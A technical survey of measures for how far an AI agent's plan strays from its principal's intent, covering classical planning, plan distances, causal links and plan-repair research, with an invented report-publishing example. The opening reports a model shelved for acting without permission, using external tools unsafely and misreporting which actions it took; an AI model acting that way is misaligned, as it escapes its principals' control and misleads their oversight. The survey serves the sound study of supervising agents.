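# Measuring how far an AI agent's plan strays from what its principal intended

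## Plans, principals and the plan that was intended

Measures of plan deviation quantify the gap between what an AI agent plans to do and what its principal, the person or organisation that set the task, intended. The principal often describes the task in a sentence or two, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. These steps are rarely exactly the ones the principal would have chosen. Most of the differences don't matter, but some cause damage.

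Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions leading to a goal, have compared plans for roughly two decades. Depending on the measure, they look at the plans' actions, how those actions depend on one another, the states of the world along the way, the outcome, or what an observer would have expected.

AI companies now base release decisions on judgements of this kind. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, in a statement published in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In the Wall Street Journal, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*,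 reported that the model would push ahead on a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It had regressed from its predecessor both in this area and in honesty about which actions it had and had not taken. For the Associated Press, Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, a capability that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

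To say that one model strays further than another, a tester needs to define straying and measure how much of it occurred. An agent that signs up for an outside file-sharing service to finish a job has departed from the principal's plan, and so has one that makes the charts before the tables, but a useful measure should distinguish between these departures.

### Classical planning

Nearly all the measures are based on classical planning, the simplest formal model of acting towards a goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the usual version, called STRIPS. A STRIPS planning problem consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, a starting state, a goal and a cost for each action.

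A fact is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the report exists". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Each action *a* comes with three sets of facts. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must all be true before the agent can take the action. Its add effects, add(*a*), are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects, del(*a*), are the facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state *s*, taking the action leads to the state

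*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. Sreedharan and colleagues use "plan" for any sequence of actions and "valid plan" for one that reaches the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same problem costs less.

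The goal is itself a set of facts, usually a small one. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the agent has to bring about the facts in the goal, and that the values of all other facts "do not matter". This is convenient for whoever writes the problem, since nobody wants to list everything in the world that should stay as it is, but it also causes much of the difficulty in capturing what the principal intended.

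In this heavily simplified model, every action works and has exactly its listed effects, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. None of this holds for an agent that works through a web browser. Such an agent leaves behind a trajectory, the record of what it did and observed during the task, but it may never have had a complete plan.

### A running example

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to get a report approved and published. At the start, the only true fact is that the company's database exists. The goal consists of two facts, *approved* and *published*. The agent can choose from seven actions.

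| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| export | database | figures | nothing |
| draft | figures | report | nothing |
| approve | report | approved | nothing |
| publish | report | published | nothing |
| extract | database | figures | nothing |
| compose | figures | report | nothing |
| delete | none | nothing | database |

The company has a particular plan in mind, and the agent might produce that one or any of three others.

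| Plan | Actions in order |
| --- | --- |
| Intended | export, draft, approve, publish |
| REORDERED | export, draft, publish, approve |
| SUBSTITUTED | extract, compose, approve, publish |
| DELETING | export, draft, approve, publish, delete |

The intended plan starts in the state {database}. Exporting adds *figures*, drafting adds *report*, and the last two actions add *approved* and *published*, so all five facts are true at the end. REORDERED and SUBSTITUTED finish in the same state. DELETING finishes with the database gone and the other four facts true. Since the goal does not include the database, all four sequences reach the goal, and a program that checks only for the goal accepts them all.

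Most people would probably call SUBSTITUTED harmless because extract and compose have the same preconditions and effects as the actions they replace. REORDERED is less clear. In many organisations, approval is meant to decide whether publication goes ahead, so publishing first defeats its purpose. But the action table requires only that the report exist before it is published. Whether the company would mind depends on what it wanted approval for, which nobody wrote down.

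Cost is of limited help. If every action costs one unit, DELETING costs five and the others four, so a planner that minimizes cost will never produce it. But an agent that habitually cleans up after a job might. The extra unit also doesn't measure damage, since a fifth action that wrote a line to a log file would add the same cost.

### Distances and the Jaccard formula

In mathematics a distance is a function *d* that assigns a number to any two objects and has four properties. The number is never negative. It is zero exactly when the two objects are the same. It does not depend on the order in which one takes them, so *d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*y*, *x*). Finally, a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

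*d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*).

This last property, the triangle inequality, lets us bound the total change in an agent's plan from the size of each revision. If each of two revisions moves the plan by at most 0.1, the final plan is at most 0.2 from the original.

The distance that recurs most often between plans is the Jaccard distance, which compares two sets. It is one minus the number of elements the sets share, divided by the number of elements found in either:

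*d*(*X*, *Y*) = 1 − |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|.

The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two of their four distinct elements, so their distance is 0.5. Identical sets have distance 0, and sets with nothing in common have distance 1. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) applies this distance to the sets of actions in two plans and to their sets of causal links. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and a later action needs that fact. The paper also applies the distance to single states, which are sets of facts.

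The Jaccard distance has all four properties when it compares sets, but it can lose one of them when it compares plans. A set doesn't record order or repetition, so two plans that differ only in those respects become the same set and have a distance of zero. Many "distances" between plans can likewise be zero for plans that differ.

The formula is also symmetric, so an agent that adds a backup missing from the reference plan gets the same score as one that leaves out a backup the reference plan includes, as long as the plans are otherwise the same. A principal may well care about only one of these changes. The score for a single difference also shrinks as plans get longer. One unrequested action on top of 99 requested ones gives a distance of 0.01, whatever that action does.

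### What can stand for the intention

Measuring how far a plan strays from what the principal intended means comparing the plan with an intention that nobody observes. A company that asks for a report has probably never thought through the steps, and may have no view on most of them until it sees one it dislikes. Anyone measuring deviation therefore has to use a substitute for the intention, and the choice of substitute can affect the result as much as the formula does.

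A single expected plan is the easiest stand-in for the plan the principal intended. The principal writes down the steps, or an expert does the task once and the tester keeps the record. With this method, every legitimate alternative, including SUBSTITUTED, counts as deviation.

A set of acceptable plans is more forgiving. The natural score is the distance to the nearest plan in the set, so an agent isn't penalized for choosing one good plan over another. But the set is hard to write down. Even the example above has two ways to get the figures, two ways to write the report and two orders for the last two actions, which makes eight plans of four actions each. Someone has to decide whether the four that publish before approval belong in the set. For a task with fifty steps, nobody can list and check the plans by hand, and any acceptable plan missing from the set will look like a deviation.

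Using the stated goal requires no extra work from the principal, since the goal came with the task. But any plan that reaches the goal then counts as what the principal wanted, so DELETING passes unless someone added the database to the goal.

With a model of the principal's beliefs, the tester can work out the expected plan instead of asking for it. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the agent's own planning model from a human observer's model of the agent, which may contain different actions, costs or goals. If the company believes that the publishing system stays locked until someone approves the report, it will expect approval to come first, even though the agent's own model has no such lock. The principal's beliefs can also be wrong in ways that make the expected plan useless as a standard because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, the agent may be unable to execute a plan that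 fits the human's model. The agent also has only an estimate of the human's model.

The remaining candidate is the principal's preferences. Nguyen and colleagues define a user's preferences as an ordering of all the plans that solve a problem, in which some pairs may be unranked. This ordering shows which of two ranked plans the principal prefers, but not by how much. Measuring the gap requires a value for each plan. The gap is then the difference in value between the agent's plan and the best one available.

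Principals seldom know their preferences that precisely. Nguyen and colleagues work through a case in which the user wants a plan that is both quick and cheap but cannot state the trade-off. They score a plan as *w* × time + (1 − *w*) × cost, where lower is better and the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. Only three of the seven plans in their example can be best: one with time 4 and cost 25, one with time 7 and cost 15, and one with time 12 and cost 5. The slow, cheap plan is best when *w* is below 2/3, the fast, expensive one when *w* is above 10/13 (about 0.77), and the middle one only in the narrow band between. Two principals with weights of 0.65 and 0.8 would both say something like "speed matters more", but the slowest of the three plans suits the first and the fastest suits the second.

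The stand-ins that require little from the principal therefore tend to miss things, and the ones that would catch them require knowledge that principals may not have. A deviation score means little unless the tester states which stand-in they used.

### What the distances were built for

Most measures of distance between plans were developed for purposes other than monitoring agents. One such purpose is plan repair, in which a planner fixes a plan that no longer works while keeping as much of the old one as possible. Another is generating a varied set of plans when the user's preferences are unknown, so that one of them might suit. This requires a measure of how different the plans are.

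Nguyen and colleagues use a small calculation to justify offering the user varied plans. Suppose five plans solve a problem, and the user would rank two of them at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom. The planner picks two plans without access to this ranking. If both come from the same level, the chance that the pair includes a top plan is 1/2. If they come from different levels, it is 3/4. Since the planner lacks the ranking, it uses the distance between plans as a substitute. They assume, reasonably, that plans which differ in their actions, states or causal links are less likely to please the user equally. However, a distant plan may be much better or much worse than the one at hand.

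Some of the applications that Nguyen and colleagues list are a little closer to supervision. In one, a user who is helping to combine web services asks for a varied set of plans, picks one, and then asks for others similar to it, so the chosen plan serves as a reference. But their formal problem is to find *k* plans that are all at least *d* apart from each other, whereas a rule for an agent would require its plan to be at most *d* from the reference.

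Setting a maximum distance between plans instead of a minimum changes which errors are serious. If a planner enforcing a minimum wrongly treats two equivalent plans as far apart, the user gets a less varied list of options. A supervisor enforcing a maximum risks accepting a plan that scores as close to the reference but differs from it in the one respect the principal cared about, which in the example is the database.

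## Comparing plans by their actions

The most direct way to compare two plans is to count the actions that appear in one but not the other. This requires only the two lists of actions and a rule for deciding when two actions are the same, not a model of the world or a description of what the actions do. Anyone can check the result by recounting. A planner can also search for the plan with the lowest count, which shows how close to the original an agent could have stayed.

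Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, used this measure for plans that fail. The world may turn out to differ from what the planner expected, or the goal may change, and the agent then needs a new plan. Plan stability is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. For an old plan *P* and a new plan *Q*, the measure is

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = |*P* \ *Q*| + |*Q* \ *P*|,

where *P* \ *Q* stands for the actions of *P* that are missing from *Q*. The lower the number, the more stable the new plan.

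The reasons given for wanting stability concern the people and systems around the agent. Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, summarize these reasons as avoiding surprise, irritation and wasted effort. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, also mention the mental load on people who watch the agent and the strain on whatever carries out the plan.

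The best reason to count the actions that differ between two plans is probably that the count roughly estimates the work of checking the new plan. Talamadupula and colleagues call the effort of comparing a new plan with the old one "reverification complexity". In their example, a changed plan for a planetary rover must satisfy human controllers on Earth as well as mechanical and electrical checks on board. If the controllers have already approved the old plan, they have to check each new action and whether a later step needs any of the missing ones. The argument is weaker for a principal who described the task in one sentence and never approved any steps.

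### Repairing a plan or starting again

Fox and colleagues compared plan repair with replanning, in which the planner discards the old plan and solves the new problem from scratch.

Fox and colleagues' repair method builds on LPG, a planner that starts with a faulty or incomplete plan and adds or removes an action at each step. Roberts and colleagues explain that a later version of LPG scores each possible change by counting the facts that actions need but nothing supplies, and the actions that conflict with each other. When the search starts from an old plan that is mostly sound, it has few faults to fix and can leave much of the plan alone. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, repair preserved more of the old plan than replanning did, and it could also be faster.

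In those experiments, the disruption always came before the agent's first action. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) extended the method to disruptions partway through the plan. They gave LPG the state in which the disruption occurred and the remaining part of the plan. They used 30 problems from the Openstacks domain and 20 each from Rovers and Satellite, and ran each of them ten times. Each run had a random disruption, such as a lost sample or a power failure, that made the rest of the plan unworkable.

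In experiments by Goldman and colleagues, repair kept plans closer to the original than replanning did, both with LPG and with SHOPFIXER, their own repair system. LPG repaired plans clearly faster than it replanned on Openstacks, but on most Rovers problems both took about 0.02 seconds, too little time for a difference to show. Goldman and colleagues also measured closeness with a distance based on file compression, because they consider the action count unreliable. Their results therefore support repair as a way of keeping plans similar, but provide little evidence about whether the count is a good measure of similarity.

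### Putting the count on a scale

Dividing *D* by the number of distinct actions in either plan makes plans of different lengths comparable. If no action repeats, the result is the Jaccard distance between the two sets of actions, the usual form of action distance.

In the running example, REORDERED has the same actions as the intended plan, so its action distance is 0. SUBSTITUTED and the intended plan share two of their six distinct actions, so the distance is 4/6, or 0.67. DELETING has all four intended actions and one more, so its distance is 1/5, or 0.20.

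Few principals would agree with this ranking. Swapping two tools for exact equivalents scores more than three times as high as deleting the database, and publishing before approval gets no penalty at all. The comparison uses only the names of the actions, and the names "extract" and "export" don't show that the two do the same thing. The measure takes little compute because it needs no model of the world, but without one it can't distinguish actions by what they do.

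### Taking order into account

Talamadupula and colleagues object that the count ignores order, even though the same actions in a different order may lead to different results.

One remedy is to compare the plans position by position and divide the number of mismatches by the length of the longer plan. This works badly when the agent inserts an action early on. Suppose the agent fetches the figures twice, with the plan extract, export, draft, approve, publish. It has kept all the intended actions in the right order, but each is now one place late, so all five positions differ and the distance is 1.

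*Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) avoids this problem with the method that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, even if other actions come in between. The distance is the number of actions outside that list, whether missing or extra, divided by the combined length of the plans. In one of the paper's examples, the reference plan is A B C D and the agent's plan is Y A C Z. The longest common subsequence is A C, so B and D are missing, Y and Z are extra, and the distance is 4/8 = 0.5. This is a form of edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another, that allows only insertions and deletions.

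The plan that fetches the figures twice now gets 1/9, or 0.11. For the three alternatives in the running example, the measures give these results:

| Plan | Unshared actions | Action distance | Position by position | Common subsequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REORDERED | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SUBSTITUTED | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DELETING | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The measures that respect order penalize REORDERED, as a company that wants approval before publication would hope. But they penalize harmless changes of order just as much. Swapping two neighbouring actions in a four-step plan always adds a penalty of 0.25 under the common-subsequence measure, whether the agent published before approval or made the charts before the tables. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the first action matters to the second, which a list of action names doesn't show.

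Dividing by the combined length also means that the distance can violate the triangle inequality. The plans A B and B A are 0.5 apart, but each is only 0.2 from the plan A B A, so going through A B A gives a total of only 0.4. Patrón and Birch combine this distance with a comparison of the final states, and write that their full measure has the properties of a distance. But the full measure also violates the triangle inequality if the three plans in this example end in the same state, which is possible. A supervisor who allows at most 0.2 per revision therefore can't conclude that two revisions move the plan by at most 0.4. The undivided number of insertions and deletions does satisfy the triangle inequality.

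### Finding the nearest valid plan

LPG searches for a plan close to the old one but doesn't guarantee that it will find the closest. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) shows how to rewrite the repair problem as an ordinary planning problem in which a plan's cost equals its distance from the old plan. Any planner guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan will therefore find one as close as possible to the old plan.

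*Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) illustrates what "nearest" means with an agent that walks across a grid to fetch a key. Its plan has seven moves, but after the first it meets a wall. The direct new route has six moves, of which only the last comes from the old plan. This route adds five moves and drops six old ones, for a distance of 11. Alternatively, the agent can go around the wall in four moves and then follow the last four moves of the old plan. This adds four moves and drops three old ones, for a distance of 7. It is the nearest valid plan, although it is two moves longer than the direct route.

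The rewritten problem works as follows:

1. For each step of the old plan, the planner gets a free copy of the action, which it can use once. The copy has the same effects as the original and also ticks that step off a checklist.
2. Every action that is not in the old plan costs 1.
3. An action from the old plan also costs 1 each time the planner uses it more often than the old plan did.
4. When the new plan is complete, the planner can take a free "switch" action. After that it can only give up on old steps that are still unticked, at a cost of 1 each.
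5. The goal is the original goal plus a complete checklist.

Each added or dropped action thus carries a penalty of 1, and the penalties sum to *D*. Without the checklist, dropping an old step would carry no penalty. Saetti and Scala prove that the new problem has a solution exactly when the old one does, and that the solution with the lowest total penalty is a valid plan at minimum distance. The additions to the problem grow only in proportion to the old plan's length.

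Their version of *D* counts repeated actions separately, which matters for supervision. If an agent publishes the report ten times instead of once, its plan has the same *set* of actions as the intended plan, so the Jaccard distance between them is 0, but *D* is 9.

Suppose that, in the running example, exporting requires a licence and the licence has expired. The planner can use extract, which adds 1 to the distance, then the copies of draft, approve and publish, which add nothing. It can then take the switch action and give up on export, which adds another 1, for a total of 2. SUBSTITUTED would have a distance of 4, because it also replaces draft with compose. But the sequence extract, draft, publish, approve is also at the minimum distance of 2. The method guarantees only that the plan is at the minimum distance, so the planner may return this sequence, which publishes before approval.

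#### How the method performed

In the 2025 tests, Saetti and Scala took problems from seven domains of the 2018 International Planning Competition. They changed each starting state by carrying out one, two or five random actions and used the shortest plan from the competition as the old plan. This produced 694 repair problems, each with a 30-minute limit.

Staying close to the old plan didn't make the problems much harder. Delfi1, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, solved 222 problems by repair and 243 by replanning. After one random action, repair solved 83 problems and replanning solved 82, but after five, repair solved only 71 to replanning's 79. Saetti and Scala suggest that the old actions become less useful the more the situation has changed.

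The differences in distance were much larger. On the problems that Delfi1 solved both ways, the average distance from the old plan was 37.5 with replanning and 10.4 with repair in the Spider domain, and 28.9 and 0.67 in Termes. A planner that ignores the old plan can evidently end up much further from it than necessary.

Repair's advantage in the number of problems solved has held up less well. Saetti and Scala reported in 2022 that, with a simple blind search, repair solved 189 problems and replanning solved 118. In the 2025 paper, the figures were 193 and 181, so replanning had nearly caught up.

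The guarantee also disappears if the planner returns a reasonable solution that may not be optimal. With LAMA, a fast planner of this kind, repair produced Termes plans at an average distance of 1,028 from the old plan, compared with 683 for replanning. The old plans in this domain were very long, and Saetti and Scala think they gave the search little useful guidance.

Saetti and Scala also ran LPG-adapt, the version of LPG that repairs plans, which could handle three of the seven domains. It solved more problems than their method with Delfi1 in two of these domains and the same number in the third, but its plans were further from the originals in all three. The widest gap was in the Agricola domain, where the average distance was 110 for LPG-adapt and 18 for their method. An agent that seems to have strayed far from its plan may therefore have had a much closer alternative that its planner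 failed to find.

Another version accepts several old plans and finds the valid plan nearest to any of them. This suits a principal who has a set of acceptable plans. The planner first chooses which old plan to adapt, and this choice does not add to the distance. Having more plans makes it more likely that one is close, but it also makes the search harder. Delfi1 solved 196 problems with two old plans and 181 with five. Even the running example may have as many as eight acceptable plans.

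### Repair in hierarchical plans

Many planners produce more than a flat list of actions. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner uses a library of recipes to break a large task into smaller ones until only actions remain. The result is a tree with the actions at the ends of its branches. Two such plans can share many actions even if the planner chose different recipes for them.

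*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three repair methods for such plans and finds that each implies a different definition of repair. REWRITE requires the new plan to begin with exactly the actions the agent has already taken, and the whole sequence must follow from the recipes. It is not designed to preserve the rest of the old plan. SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER are designed to change as small a part of the tree as possible, and they may restart a failed task.

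Suppose the running example has a task called "produce the report" with two recipes: export then draft, or extract then compose. The agent exports the figures and then finds that draft doesn't work. SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER can try the other recipe, which gives export, extract, compose, approve, publish. REWRITE rules this out because neither recipe yields export, extract, compose, so it finds no repair.

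A small change to the tree is also not always a small change to the list of actions. The repaired plan above adds two actions and drops one, so *D* is 3. Going straight from export to compose would also work and has a *D* of 2, but it follows neither recipe. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that SHOPFIXER loses the old plan for the tasks that come after the one it repairs, so it can also change more than necessary there.

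Zaidins and colleagues proved that IPYHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFIXER can, and that REWRITE and IPYHOPPER can each produce some repairs that neither of the other methods can. In speed tests on Openstacks, Rovers and Satellite, REWRITE was often the slowest because it recomputes so much of the plan. SHOPFIXER's more elaborate analysis helped on larger problems, while the simpler IPYHOPPER could be faster on small ones. The definitions matter more to a principal than the speeds, because "stick to the plan" may refer to the recipe, the actions or the part already carried out. A repair can be faithful to one of these but not another.

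### Padding and permutation

Roberts and colleagues studied planners that generate many different plans for the same problem and found that measures based on unshared actions were misleading about how varied the plans were. Some of the plans only added pointless actions to a shorter plan, and others only reordered the same actions.

Two measures, uniqueness and parsimony, expose redundancy among plans and within them. Uniqueness discards a plan if it reorders another plan's actions or contains all of them plus extras. Parsimony indicates how much of a plan is necessary. A search program looks for the shortest valid plan that uses only the given plan's actions, and the parsimony ratio is the length of that shortest plan divided by the length of the given plan. A ratio of 1 means that the plan contains no unnecessary actions.

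Roberts and colleagues gave each method up to ten hours per problem to find as many as 1,000 plans. One method, Diversity-A*, uses the count of unshared actions to steer its search towards variety. In the Depot domain, it found 1,848 plans, of which only 54 were unique. A search that chose actions at random found 4,517 plans, of which 3,181 were unique, but its average parsimony ratio was 0.74, meaning that about a quarter of a typical plan was unnecessary.

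Padding a plan with pointless actions is less of a problem for a supervisor who sets a maximum distance than for someone who wants variety and looks for high scores. An added action that isn't in the reference plan can only increase the distance, so padding doesn't help an agent stay under the maximum. Repeating an action already in the plan leaves the distance unchanged in the Jaccard form, which ignores repetition.

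Uniqueness would be a poor filter for this purpose, however. It treats DELETING as a padded copy of the intended plan and discards it, although the added action destroys the database. Parsimony is more useful. DELETING has a ratio of 4/5, and the search that computes this ratio also identifies delete as the action the goal didn't require. A supervisor could ask the agent to justify every such action. But the search needs to know each action's preconditions and effects, so this remedy loses the main advantage of counting. It also wouldn't flag a harmful action that the goal requires.

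### Actions that other parties rely on

The count gives every unshared action the same weight. Goldman and colleagues point out that replacing one truck with another counts as much as replacing the truck with a boat. The count is also the same whether or not anyone else was depending on the truck.

Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, address both points with a measure that compares the objects in a plan, such as vehicles and drivers, as well as its actions. The measure pairs each action in the new plan with the most similar action in the old one. A pair earns one point for each object that appears in both actions, half a point for each different object of the same type, and one point if both actions are of the same kind. The distance between the two actions is 1 minus the ratio of these points to the number of distinct objects and action names in the pair. The plan's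 commitment distance is the average of these distances over its actions.

In the first example, a driver takes a package to another town by truck, and the truck breaks down. The loading action involves the package, a driver, a truck and a location. If a new plan changes only the truck, this action scores 4.5 out of 6, so its distance is 0.25. The average over all five actions is 0.27. For a plan that also changes the driver, it is 0.457. The action distance is 1 for both plans because every action involves the truck and so counts as different.

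Another example shows how choosing the nearest plan by action count can harm another agent. Agent A plans to drive a van to a city, where agent B will pick it up for a delivery to a village that trucks can't reach. Then A's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A can either send a new driver with an available truck or have the driver fetch the van first. Using the truck leaves 10 unshared actions and fetching the van leaves 14, so the truck plan is nearer by action count. But if A uses the truck, B finds no van in the city and loses 368 units of time. The plan to fetch the van, which B needs, is nearer by commitment distance, at 0.40 compared with 0.57 for the truck plan.

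Babli and colleagues tested the idea in 60 trials, using 20 two-agent problems in each of three domains. When the disruption was avoidable, repair guided by commitment caused fewer changes to the other agent's plan than replanning or repair guided by stability. When the disruption was unavoidable, repair guided by commitment caused less lost time than the other two approaches. Each approach used a different planner, though, so some of the difference may come from the planners.

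The measure ignores dropped actions because it averages only over the actions in the new plan. A plan that leaves out a promised delivery can therefore have a commitment distance of 0 if its remaining actions all come from the old plan. The measure also rewards keeping any object, whether or not anyone else needs it. Reusing the van helps B only because B happens to be waiting for it.

Talamadupula and colleagues propose listing the commitments. If the rover Spirit relies on the rover Opportunity to send its results to Earth, a new plan for Opportunity has to account for that, no matter how many other actions change. Listing commitments protects what other parties need and leaves the agent free to change the rest of its plan. But those parties have to tell the agent what they rely on, and Babli and colleagues designed their measure for settings where agents communicate little after making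 their plans.

A principal could also keep the count but give actions different weights. Saetti and Scala's method adds 1 to the distance for every added or dropped action, but it would work just as well with other weights. If adding delete had a weight of 10 and every other change had a weight of 1, DELETING would be at a distance of 10 from the intended plan and SUBSTITUTED at 4. The principal would have to set these weights before seeing the agent's plan, and an action that nobody had thought of would still have a weight of 1.

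## Comparing plans by how their actions depend on one another

A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and that a later action needs that fact. Comparing causal links therefore tests whether two plans include their actions for the same reasons, which lists of action names don't show.

The best argument for this approach is that it can separate changes of order that matter from those that don't. If an agent makes the charts before the tables, and neither needs the other, every link stays the same and the distance is zero. But if the plan is to back up a file and then edit it, and the agent edits first, the backup contains the edited version and can't be used to undo the edit. The two actions are the same, but the backup now gets its file from the edit instead of the starting state. As long as the model treats the edited file as a product of the edit, a link changes and the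 distance rises.

Links also show when an action has lost its purpose. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) describes a robot that has to collect two objects from two rooms. Just after it enters the first room, someone hands it the object from the second. The program follows the links backwards from the goal. Grasping the second object served only the goal, preparing it served only the grasp, and driving to the second room served only those two steps, so the program removes all three actions.

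### Extracting the links

To extract a full set of links, a program adds two dummy actions to the plan. The start action makes the facts of the starting state true, and the goal action has the goal facts as its preconditions. Borrajo and Veloso's method works backwards through the plan. With a start action added, it goes as follows:

1. List each goal fact as a need of the goal action.
2. Take the last action in the plan. If it makes a needed fact true, record a link and cross off the need.
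3. Add that action's own preconditions to the list of needs.
4. Do the same for each earlier action in turn.
5. Link any remaining needs to the start action.

For the intended plan in the running example, this gives six links.

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | database | export |
| export | figures | draft |
| draft | report | approve |
| draft | report | publish |
| approve | approved | goal |
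| publish | published | goal |

The causal-link distance between two plans is the Jaccard distance between their sets of causal links. REORDERED has the same six links as the intended plan, so its distance is 0. SUBSTITUTED shares only the two links to the goal with the intended plan. Together the two plans have ten distinct links, so the distance is 8/10, or 0.80.

That is even higher than SUBSTITUTED's action distance of 0.67, because replacing an action also changes every link it takes part in. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans share two of their four distinct actions, so their action distance is 0.5, but their causal-link distance is 4/7, or 0.57. Actions in links are still identified by name, so equivalent tools still count as different. A modeller could fix this by treating actions with identical preconditions and effects as the same action, which would reduce SUBSTITUTED's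 distance to 0.

DELETING is more worrying. According to the action table, delete has no preconditions and makes nothing true, so it has no links and the plan's distance is 0. A modeller might reasonably add the precondition that the database must exist, which would create a seventh link, from start to delete, and raise the distance to 1/7, or 0.14. But this link doesn't lead to the goal, so the distance would return to 0 if only links that do were counted. Causal links record what actions provide, so they leave out what an action destroys unless a later action in the plan needed it.

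### One plan, several sets of links

Nguyen and colleagues mention that a plan may have several valid sets of causal links. The plan that fetches the figures twice (extract, export, draft, approve, publish) is an example. A program that works backwards finds export first and records it as the source of the figures for draft. A program that works forwards and keeps the first source it finds would record extract. Both are right, since the figures are available from the first step onwards. Each set has seven links, six of them shared, so the distance between the plan and itself can be 2/8, or 0.25.

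SHOP3, the planner on which Goldman and colleagues built their repair system, prevents this by always linking a fact to the latest action that made it true. But this rule doesn't settle every case. Goldman and colleagues explain that if an action requires some employee to be at a monitoring station, and several are, SHOP3 records a link for only one of the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues had no fixed rule and took whichever links their constraint solver's solution happened to contain.

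Programs also differ in whether they include the start action. Borrajo and Veloso record no links from the starting state, so their six-action robot plan has nine links instead of the fourteen it would have with a start action. In the running example, leaving out the start action lowers SUBSTITUTED's distance from 0.80 to 0.75. These differences are small, but a supervisor who sets a maximum distance also has to specify the extraction rule, because otherwise the same plan may pass one check and fail another.

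### Comparing partial orders

A plan's dependencies can also be represented as a partial order, which requires some actions to come before others and leaves the remaining order open. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) compare plans this way in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, using what they call a flexibility measure. They extract a partial order from each plan as small groups of actions. The similarity of two plans is the number of groups they share divided by the number of distinct groups across the two plans.

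The paper's example is a pair of ten-action plans for a planetary rover. The plans have the same actions and differ only in the position of action 37 (the paper's numbering), which comes fifth in one and last in the other.

| Plan | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| Action 37 fifth | {1, 7}, {5}, {11, 37}, {13, 19}, {15}, {22}, {24} |
| Action 37 last | {1, 7}, {5, 11}, {13, 19}, {15}, {22}, {24, 37} |

Four of the nine distinct groups appear in both plans, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44, and the distance is 0.56. The action distance is 0.

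It is hard to tell how much of that 0.56 reflects a real difference. Actions 5 and 11 come third and fourth in both plans, after the same two actions, but the extraction groups them together in only one plan. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose a simple extraction method because it was fast, and its results seem to depend on the order in which the actions are listed. The measure therefore lacks the main advantage of comparing causal links, which is that harmless reordering doesn't count as a difference.

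The flexibility measure also does badly when plans use equivalent resources. In one test by Abdelwahed and colleagues, two 15-action plans moved the same crates in the same way with different trucks. The flexibility measure gave a similarity of 0.14, even lower than the 0.25 from comparing actions. In another test, two plans differed only in which of two objects a satellite photographed first. The researchers considered these plans similar, but the flexibility measure again failed to reflect this. They did not test causal-link distance because earlier research had found action distance better at producing varied plans, which is a poor reason to rule it out for supervision.

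### A safeguard missing from the model

REORDERED has a causal-link distance of 0 even though it publishes the report before anyone has approved it. In the action table, approval and publication each contribute to the goal but not to each other, so their order doesn't affect the distance, just as the order of the charts and the tables doesn't.

A defender of causal links can reply that the table is wrong. If the company wants nothing published without approval, *approved* should be a precondition of publish. The intended plan then has a seventh link, from approve to publish, and REORDERED is no longer a valid plan.

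This works, but the distance adds nothing, because any program that checks preconditions will reject REORDERED without comparing it to another plan. The modeller also has to think of the safeguard in advance.

The new precondition also makes the table mix what the agent *can* do with what it *may* do, because the publishing software will still accept an unapproved report. Someone who uses the table to predict what might go wrong will wrongly conclude that early publication is impossible. The rule also has no exceptions, so if the company would want an urgent correction published at once, the modeller has to add another action with its own preconditions and decide when the agent may use it.

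### Recovering dependencies from an agent's record

All of this requires someone to have written down each action's preconditions and effects, which is rare for agents that work with software tools. A tool usually comes with a description and a list of inputs, and the trajectory shows which tools the agent called and what they returned. Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE* that no such record shows what a step relied on.

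Researchers have tried several ways to recover the dependencies between actions. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) record a dependency when at least four consecutive characters of one tool call's output reappear in the inputs of a later call. For example, a call that looks up a customer may return an ID that the agent then uses to look up an order. In 105 trajectories from a simulated retail help desk, they found 286 dependencies among 1,129 pairs of calls.

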